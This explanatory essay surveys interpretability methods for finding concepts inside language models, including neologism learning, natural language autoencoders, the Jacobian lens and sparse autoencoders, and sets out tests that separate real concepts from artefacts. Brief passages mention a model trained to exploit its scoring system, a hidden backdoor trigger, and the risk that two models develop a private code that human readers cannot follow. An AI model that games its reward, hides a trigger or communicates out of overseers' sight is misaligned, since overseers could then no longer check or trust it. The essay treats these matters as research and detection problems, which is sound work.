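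In that case people taught the model a human concept. Another trial started from the model's own judgments, training a word on the difference between the answers Gemma scored highest and lowest. When asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when asked for an "extremely not good" recipe, it refused. Gemma's average scores for the two kinds of answer were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The researchers learned about Gemma's preferences, including that it scores refusals low, but they didn't need a new concept to understand them.

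### "Give me a lack answer"

The later study trained one new word on one-sentence answers. Gemma's ordinary answers to the same questions averaged 42.9 sentences. The word worked almost perfectly, and the team asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The list included "no", "absence" and "lack", though the team had expected something like "short" or "concise".

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, reports that this looked like a failure at first. Then the team added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and Gemma's average answer fell to 15.8 sentences. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same phrase reduced the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger model, from 37 sentences to 4. The team uses the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that reliably produce a behaviour in models although people see little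 connection between the word and the behaviour. According to the blog post, asking Gemma in plain English for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same clipped tone.

Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may have picked up the association from similar training data. Testing another company's models would show whether the association is more general. The word is also less mysterious than "machine-only" suggests, since someone asked for "a lack answer" might guess that the answer should leave things out. The team did not test whether people would guess this.

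Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues compare words by how much of the gap between ordinary behaviour and the training examples each one closes. Answers averaged 42.9 sentences ordinarily and 1.2 in the training examples. "Lack" reduced the average to 15.8, closing 65 per cent of the gap, and "statement", a less surprising synonym, reduced it to 7.0, closing 86 per cent. To get longer descriptions, they asked Gemma 12 questions about each word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the answers into an instruction.

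| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long descriptions did well, but Gemma's account of the behaviour may not be the only reason. Its questionnaire answers often showed the behaviour as well as describing it, so Gemini could have inferred the instruction from how the answers were written. The team suspects this happened with "like".

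Many of the single synonyms seem to come from the starting embedding. The word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". An odd synonym may therefore reflect the training setup more than the model's understanding of the behaviour. "Lack" is harder to explain this way because it has no obvious connection with its starting word, "accurate". But "accurate" by itself shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 787 words to 597, so a fair test of "lack" would compare it with a range of arbitrary words.

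The team trained another word on answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property people can't judge by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when given five examples instead. A word for short answers, trained alongside it, produced these higher-probability answers 72 per cent of the time. When the request also called for numbers, which made short answers rare, the success rate fell to 24 per cent. Much of the new word's effect may therefore have come from making answers shorter.

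### Descriptions that can rebuild the activity

Neologism learning requires someone to choose a behaviour first. Two methods that Anthropic researchers published in 2026 instead start from a model's activations and turn them into language.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model as a pair. The verbalizer receives the activations at one point in a text and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Both learn from how close the result is to the original:

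score = 1 − squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ squared error of always guessing the average

Suppose the verbalizer described the area readings of the four metal sheets (12, 12, 7 and 25) as "medium", "medium", "small" and "large", and the reconstructor turned these words into 10, 10, 5 and 20. The squared errors would add up to 4 + 4 + 4 + 25 = 37. Always guessing the average, 14, would give a total of 178, so the score would be 1 − 37/178 = 0.79.

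Initial training on summaries written by another model brings the pair's score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three of Anthropic's Claude models.

The descriptions have led to at least one discovery about a model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user's first language as Russian well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. This cause was easy to understand, though nobody had thought to look for it before.

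Sentences also have an advantage over a fixed list of features because they can combine ideas. Anthropic studied a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The sentence descriptions also connected those habits to the general idea of exploiting the scoring system.

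### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for activity that makes a model ready to output a particular word. They calculate how a tiny change in the activations would affect the score of every token, both immediately and later in the text, and average the effects over 1,000 prompts. Suppose a push of 0.01 in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.03 on one prompt, 0.02 on another and 0.01 on a third. The average increase is 0.02, so the average rate of change is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. A table of such rates is called a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens. At each layer, it provides one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

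Averaging across contexts matters because a direction might lead to a word in a single context by accident. The J-space consists of activity that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce when added together. It accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations.

This small share strongly influences what the model can report and reason about. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

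To check that the J-space was responsible, the team split the model's representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the part outside it. They asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In each trial, they tried to replace the model's choice using only one of the two parts, with both changes scaled to the same size. The replacement entered the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials using the inside part and 5 per cent using the outside part. That second rate fell to zero when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

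Suppressing the most active J-space directions had little effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions or judged the sentiment of a text. But it lowered the model's accuracy on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, to close to zero under the strongest suppression.

### Reading the remainder

The first method leaves out between 20 and 40 per cent of a model's activity, and the second leaves out at least 90 per cent. These remainders don't measure M−H, the concepts that models have and people lack, because both contain plenty that people can describe.

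In the metal sheets example, the missing 0.21 is just the difference between "medium" and an exact area. Real descriptions lose detail in the same way because their length is limited. The scores also kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so part of the shortfall is due to training stopping when it did.

The activity outside the J-space includes information the model uses without being ready to report it. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, which requires tracking each line's length. No numbers appear in the lens during this task, but when someone asks how long the lines are, numbers appear and the model answers correctly. In another test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named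 Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Humans already have concepts for character counts and the rules of Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the features outside the J-space mostly concerned grammar and bookkeeping.

The lens can name only concepts that have their own token, so its vocabulary depends partly on how engineers divided text into tokens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes a replication on the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 27B. Chinese tokens can carry more meaning than English ones, and several that mean roughly "what does this mean?" appeared when the model read ambiguous sentences. Suppressing them seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. The reviewer suspects that other models represent the same thing but that the lens can't show it without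 a suitable token. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that some of what the lens misses in one language already has a word in another.

A high reconstruction score doesn't prove that the description is complete, either. The reconstructor is most of a language model. Given the description "a sonnet about grief", it may reproduce all the activity that such sonnets usually cause, including patterns that the description doesn't mention and nobody has named. The score therefore measures how well another copy of the model can recreate the activity from the description, not how much a human reader learns from it.

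The remainder could still contain something that people can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other methods could detect it. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words in the lens that they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they failed to recognize. Pierucci and colleagues see the boundary of the J-space as a concrete way to ask how much of a model is verbally accessible. Researchers can use the boundary to decide where to look, but most of what they have identified beyond it so far is ordinary.

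### New to the labels or new to people

Guide Labs, an AI company, instead built a language model whose concepts are separate from the start. According to its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the model divides its internal activity into about 33,000 concepts that people labelled in advance, about 100,000 that it learned without labels, and a remainder. The company describes thousands of the unlabelled concepts as novel.

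These features are novel only in the sense that nobody trained the model to have them. One responds to British spelling, and another to words for "you" in six languages. Others separate spelled-out numbers from digits or detect typing errors and broken characters. An editor would recognize all of these categories. The features show that a model can form useful categories without being given them, but not that it has categories that people lack.

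Guide Labs' naming method also makes unfamiliar concepts hard to find. Guide Labs lists the tokens that each concept promotes most strongly and labels the concept if they share a recognizable theme. If people had no category for a concept, its tokens would probably look like a random list of words, and it would go unnamed. On a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, most unlabelled concepts scored between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the labelled ones. Guide Labs suggests that the lack of human supervision may explain the gap. Some low-scoring concepts could be noise and others could be worth studying, but the scores don't show which are which.

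Another language model rated both groups as about equally clear, at 7 to 8 out of 10. These ratings are weak evidence of quality and no evidence of novelty, because the rating model judged the tokens and labels by what it had learned from human writing.

### When the explanation is invented

A model's description of its own concept can sound plausible and still be wrong. Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym for a new word after falsely describing the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and giving a false pronunciation, yet "lack" worked. "Detailed" sounds like a good synonym for the word trained on long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's responses slightly shorter. Plug-in evaluation is needed because plausibility is a poor guide to whether a synonym works. It can show that a description causes the behaviour, but not that it matches how the model represents the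 word, since two different instructions can both produce short answers.

Natural language autoencoders also produce descriptions that contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring points in the text. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction scores rose, so a higher score does not mean that a description is more accurate.

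The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code that readers can't understand. This is a real risk, since in some early runs without the practice summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up. For the finished versions, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably relying mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

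Those checks can't confirm a claim about what the model is thinking, because there is no text to compare it with. The researchers tested such claims by editing the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbits" to "mice", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though sometimes in broken English. This is only moderate evidence because adding activations related to mice might make the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned.

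A second experiment avoids that problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. This made odd answers more common than a random change of activity did, even though the edit didn't tell the model to choose an odd number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

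The experimenters could design these edits because they already understood rabbits, rhymes and rewards. For a concept people lack, they would not know which words to change or how the model's behavior should change as a result. They could still delete parts of a description and see which mattered, but nobody seems to have used this to confirm an account of an unfamiliar concept.

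## How to tell a new concept from an artefact

An unfamiliar structure inside a network may be a concept that people lack, or it may be an artefact, something that chance or the interpretability method produced and the network never learned. Five tests help tell them apart. A careful investigator would start with the tests that need only the model and leave those that need new data or volunteers until later. Schut describes a similar order for the work on AlphaZero: decide what the explanation has to achieve, locate a concept, verify that it influences the model, and then translate it for people.

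| Test | Passing | Failing | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure recurs | Other training runs and methods find it | It appears in one run only, or in untrained networks too | Used, indirectly |
| Changing it changes behaviour | The output shifts as predicted, and more than after a random change of the same size | Nothing happens, or everything gets worse | Used |
| It is not a known quantity | No familiar quantity reproduces it on new examples | A simple formula turns it into something people already use | New |
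| It predicts unseen data | Predictions made in advance hold on data from a different source | It works only on data like the training data | True |
| Others can learn and use it | Learners improve more than a control group | Learners don't improve, or the control group improves as much | New, if the learners are experts who lacked it before |

### Recurrence across training runs

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training. If SAEs simply uncovered the features a network uses, the seed would hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Each SAE had about 33,000 features. They paired features across the two SAEs and counted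 a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which means the two features' directions were at most about 45 degrees apart.

Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight. Two larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared 30 per cent. Many of the features that did not recur still made sense to a reader. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy.

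How much the features of SAEs trained from different seeds overlap depends on the method. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies that found high overlap used smaller SAEs of a different design. In their own experiments, overlap was lower for larger SAEs and increased with longer training.

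For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model, to examine what the unstable features do. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The team then removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still barely affected the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more harm. The unstable features also tended to track superficial things: 38.9 per cent of their descriptions mentioned substrings, which are fragments of words, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

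A feature that fails to recur isn't always noise. In the metal sheets example, one run might return the directions for area and half-perimeter, and another might return two mixtures of them. None of these directions would recur, but both pairs would span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable features differed between runs but together occupied much the same region of the activation space. So before discarding a feature, an investigator should check whether the space around it recurs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that whether the right unit of explanation is a neuron, a feature or a whole space is itself a hypothesis to test.

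Rare concepts are especially likely to fail this test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. A real but rare concept might therefore not appear in any run.

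### Features from untrained networks

A structure can also recur because it is in the text the network reads, even if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then judged whether the words marked in a set of passages fitted each description. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the trained and random versions scored about the same.

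Even a random network usually starts from the same list of numbers each time it reads a given word, so a feature for that word can appear without any learning. In a control where every occurrence of a word got fresh random numbers, the scores fell almost to chance. The features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in later layers, while later-layer features in the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens.

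Other comparisons do separate trained networks from random ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found little similarity between SAE features from a trained Pythia model and those from a randomized copy. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of their protein model, the matches with biological concepts disappeared. A good description is therefore weak evidence by itself, but more informative when an investigator has run the same analysis on a random network.

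Korznikov's team tried a related control on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They left the model as it was but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These partly random SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on standard measures:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
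| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random SAEs could still learn a good deal. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, and the part of the SAE that determines when a feature is active could train freely. So the comparison doesn't show that ordinary SAEs find nothing real, but it does support Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that high scores on these measures are not enough to establish that a feature is meaningful.

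### Features that track without acting

A feature can recur and have a clear description, yet have no effect on the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages with fully known rules. One language is arithmetic with each operator written before its inputs, so 3 + 2 × 5 becomes + 3 × 2 5. To write it correctly, a model has to track how many more expressions it needs. After "+ 3", for example, it needs one more.

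The team found an SAE feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. They gave the model four unfinished sequences, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and fixed the feature at a high positive value, zero or a high negative value. If the model had relied on the feature, it should have stopped too early or too late, but it produced the correct number of expressions every time. A feature for adjectives in a simplified version of English also had no visible effect on which parts of speech the model wrote.

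The model must keep count somehow, because more than 99 per cent of its output was valid. The feature may be a by-product of the count, or other parts of the activations may carry the same information. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice that shows how to distinguish these possibilities. When researchers silenced one side of a brain area that prepares movements, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move, which suggested that each side could restore the other. An investigator could likewise change several suspected carriers of the count at once.

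A change in behaviour is also easy to overinterpret. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch stops its song immediately, but a bird with permanent damage to that region recovers its song, because the temporary silencing had disrupted other regions as well. Hu's team therefore separates causal relevance (changing a part makes a difference) from causal role (what the part does). To establish a role, an investigator has to predict which quantities should change, when they should change, and which should stay the same.

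Barez and colleagues suggest three measurements of a feature's effect on behaviour. Necessity is how much of a behaviour disappears when researchers remove the feature, and sufficiency is how much remains when they keep only the feature. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested. If removing a feature lowers the score on the target behaviour by 6 points and on each of three unrelated tasks by 1 point, its specificity is 6/(6+3), or 0.67. Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers should choose a feature and its expected effect on one set of data, then test them on another set with a fixed procedure. Otherwise, a search through many features and effects will find some striking pairs by chance.

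Menon's team also tried to train SAEs to find features that affect the model's output. They mixed the SAE's feature activity for one token with that for another, and penalized the SAE if the model's output was not the corresponding mixture of the two outputs. This produced features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that changed the output as expected, though large changes to these features made the model's sentences ungrammatical. It produced none for the arithmetic language. Menon and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and acknowledge that their tiny models and artificial languages are much simpler than real ones.

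### Comparison with known quantities

A structure that recurs and has causal effects may still be a concept people already have. To check, an investigator should try to reproduce it from quantities people already use, for instance by symbolic regression. Zhang and Lipson did this when they expressed a pendulum's unnamed variables in terms of ordinary angles. The investigator should test the resulting formula on examples not used to fit it, because a formula with enough familiar quantities can match almost anything.

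Taken literally, though, the test is too strict, because it would reject new combinations of old quantities, such as the natural slope of a knot. A combination should count as new if no one had already made and used it. A structure clearly fails if it is a familiar quantity in different units. If it is an unfamiliar combination, the investigator has to search the literature and ask specialists, but this can miss things, as Goodfire's claim about fragment length shows.

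The word "unknown" can cause confusion here. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) recommends SAEs for finding unknown concepts, meaning concepts that a researcher could not have specified in advance as the answer to a question. A researcher might know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks. Finding that out would be a discovery about headlines and would not make M−H any smaller.

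### Predictions about unseen data

Peng's team also responds to the evidence that SAE features are unreliable. They argue that SAEs are more useful for listing candidate concepts when nobody knows what to look for than for detecting a concept researchers already have in mind. They accept that SAEs have done worse than simpler methods in large evaluations of detection. In one, which covered 113 tasks such as recognizing the names of basketball players, classifiers that used SAE features did not beat classifiers that used the original activations.

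Their main example is a study of news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected features that predicted how many readers clicked, and had a language model describe each one. A description such as "asks a question" is a hypothesis that anyone can test by labelling the headlines directly. This test doesn't use the feature, so it doesn't matter if the feature missed some examples or wouldn't appear if the SAE were trained with another random seed. This method's hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from several alternatives, and human raters found them more helpful.

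This is a good reply when the goal is to learn about headlines. But it doesn't show that a network uses the concept, and it works only for concepts that somebody can describe. The final test also needs new headlines, because the researchers chose the features that did well on the original ones. The Alzheimer's study had the same problem with its 2,478 candidate measures.

Hu and colleagues likewise hold that a mechanism found in a model is at first only a source of hypotheses about the world. Evidence for these hypotheses should come from outside the interpretability analysis and, where possible, from outside the model. New data from the same source are less convincing because they may have the same quirks as the original data. The first knot conjecture held on several large datasets but failed on knots that the mathematicians had built to disprove it. If no independent answer is available,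 the next best evidence is a consistency check, such as comparing the two estimates of each particle's mass in the dusty plasma.

### Learning and using the concept

By the definition used here, a concept has to help whoever has it, so the most direct evidence for one is that people who lacked it do better on new cases after learning it. If experts can already solve the test cases before the lesson, the concept probably isn't new to them. Improvement after the lesson is convincing only if it exceeds that of a control group who studied equally good examples without the concept. The grandmaster experiment lacked this comparison.

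Barez and colleagues propose measuring how many of a model's errors people can fix with and without an explanation, and how much people agree on what the explanation means. Agreement matters because two people could improve for different reasons. If they sorted new examples differently after the same explanation, that would suggest they had learned different concepts.

Testing is easier with a model as the learner than with a person. The AlphaZero team used a weaker network this way to filter out directions before involving any grandmasters. But a model's success may not carry over to people. Gemini, for example, responded to Gemma's odd synonym "lack".

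### Ten thousand candidates

Most unlabelled features are probably not new concepts, so even a good test is misleading when used alone. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 unlabelled features, of which 100 are new concepts and 9,900 are artefacts. A test that passes 90 per cent of the new concepts and 5 per cent of the artefacts will pass 90 new concepts and 495 artefacts. Only about 15 per cent of the features that pass will be new concepts.

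A second test with the same error rates changes the picture, provided that its mistakes are independent of those of the first:

| | Real concepts | Artefacts | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After two independent tests | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| After three independent tests | about 73 | about 1 | 98% |

Each test also loses some real concepts, so 27 of the original 100 are gone by the end.

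It is hard to make the tests independent. If half the artefacts that passed the first test also passed the second, because both tests have the same weakness, about 248 artefacts would remain alongside the 81 real concepts. Only 25 per cent of the candidates left would then be real. The measures on which partly random SAEs did well may share weaknesses in this way. Recurrence, causal intervention and prediction on new data have more varied weaknesses, but a quirk in the training data could still pass several of these tests. A network might learn the quirk in every run, use it, and predict well on further data from the same source.

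The result also depends on what share of the features are real concepts to begin with, which nobody knows. If only 10 of the 10,000 were real, most of the features that passed two independent tests would still be false, with about 25 artefacts and 8 real concepts passing.

### A representation nobody can name

A concept that people cannot describe is harder to test, because there is no description to check. Pierucci and colleagues suggest three criteria for recognizing one. First, researchers can reliably find a structure in the model across a defined set of contexts. Second, changing that structure affects the model's computation or behaviour. Third, attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results even though the structure stays the same. They would be more confident in a candidate if several independent methods led to it.

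A familiar concept can meet all three criteria if researchers isolate it badly. For example, neuron 1 in the metal sheets network has an activation of 0.6wh − 0.8(w + h), which has a definite value for every sheet. Raising it by 1 while holding neuron 2 fixed raises the predicted price by 1.80 euros. One person might describe what the neuron responds to as "large, squarish sheets" and another as "anything that isn't a thin strip", but neither description would fit well. An investigator might conclude that the network has a concept of sheets that people lack, when the neuron is only a mixture of area and half-perimeter.

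Testing nearby directions would expose the mistake. A change of the same size along the area direction raises the price by 3 euros, more than in any other direction, and a change along the half-perimeter direction has no effect. All of neuron 1's influence on the price therefore comes from its area component. The search is much harder in a large network, which has thousands of dimensions and many possible effects to measure.

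SAEs can create similar puzzles. Barez's team describes feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because a feature specific to that word activates instead. The two features together follow an ordinary rule, but the first seems to follow a strange one, with arbitrary exceptions, when examined alone. Investigators should therefore try to describe groups of related features as well as single ones, and repeat the analysis with SAEs of different sizes.

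A candidate that still resisted description after all this would be more interesting, but someone might yet describe it. Researchers could also try teaching the category by example, which doesn't require a description, using quizzes like those Kim and colleagues proposed for chess. If the learners sorted new inputs correctly and agreed with one another, they would have acquired a usable category, even if none of them could define it. They might have learned a mixture like neuron 1, however, so researchers would still need to check whether a neighbouring direction explained the model's behaviour better. If people failed to learn the category but a fresh network succeeded, that would be evidence that the category wasn't noise, but people might have failed because it was alien to them or because it was taught poorly.
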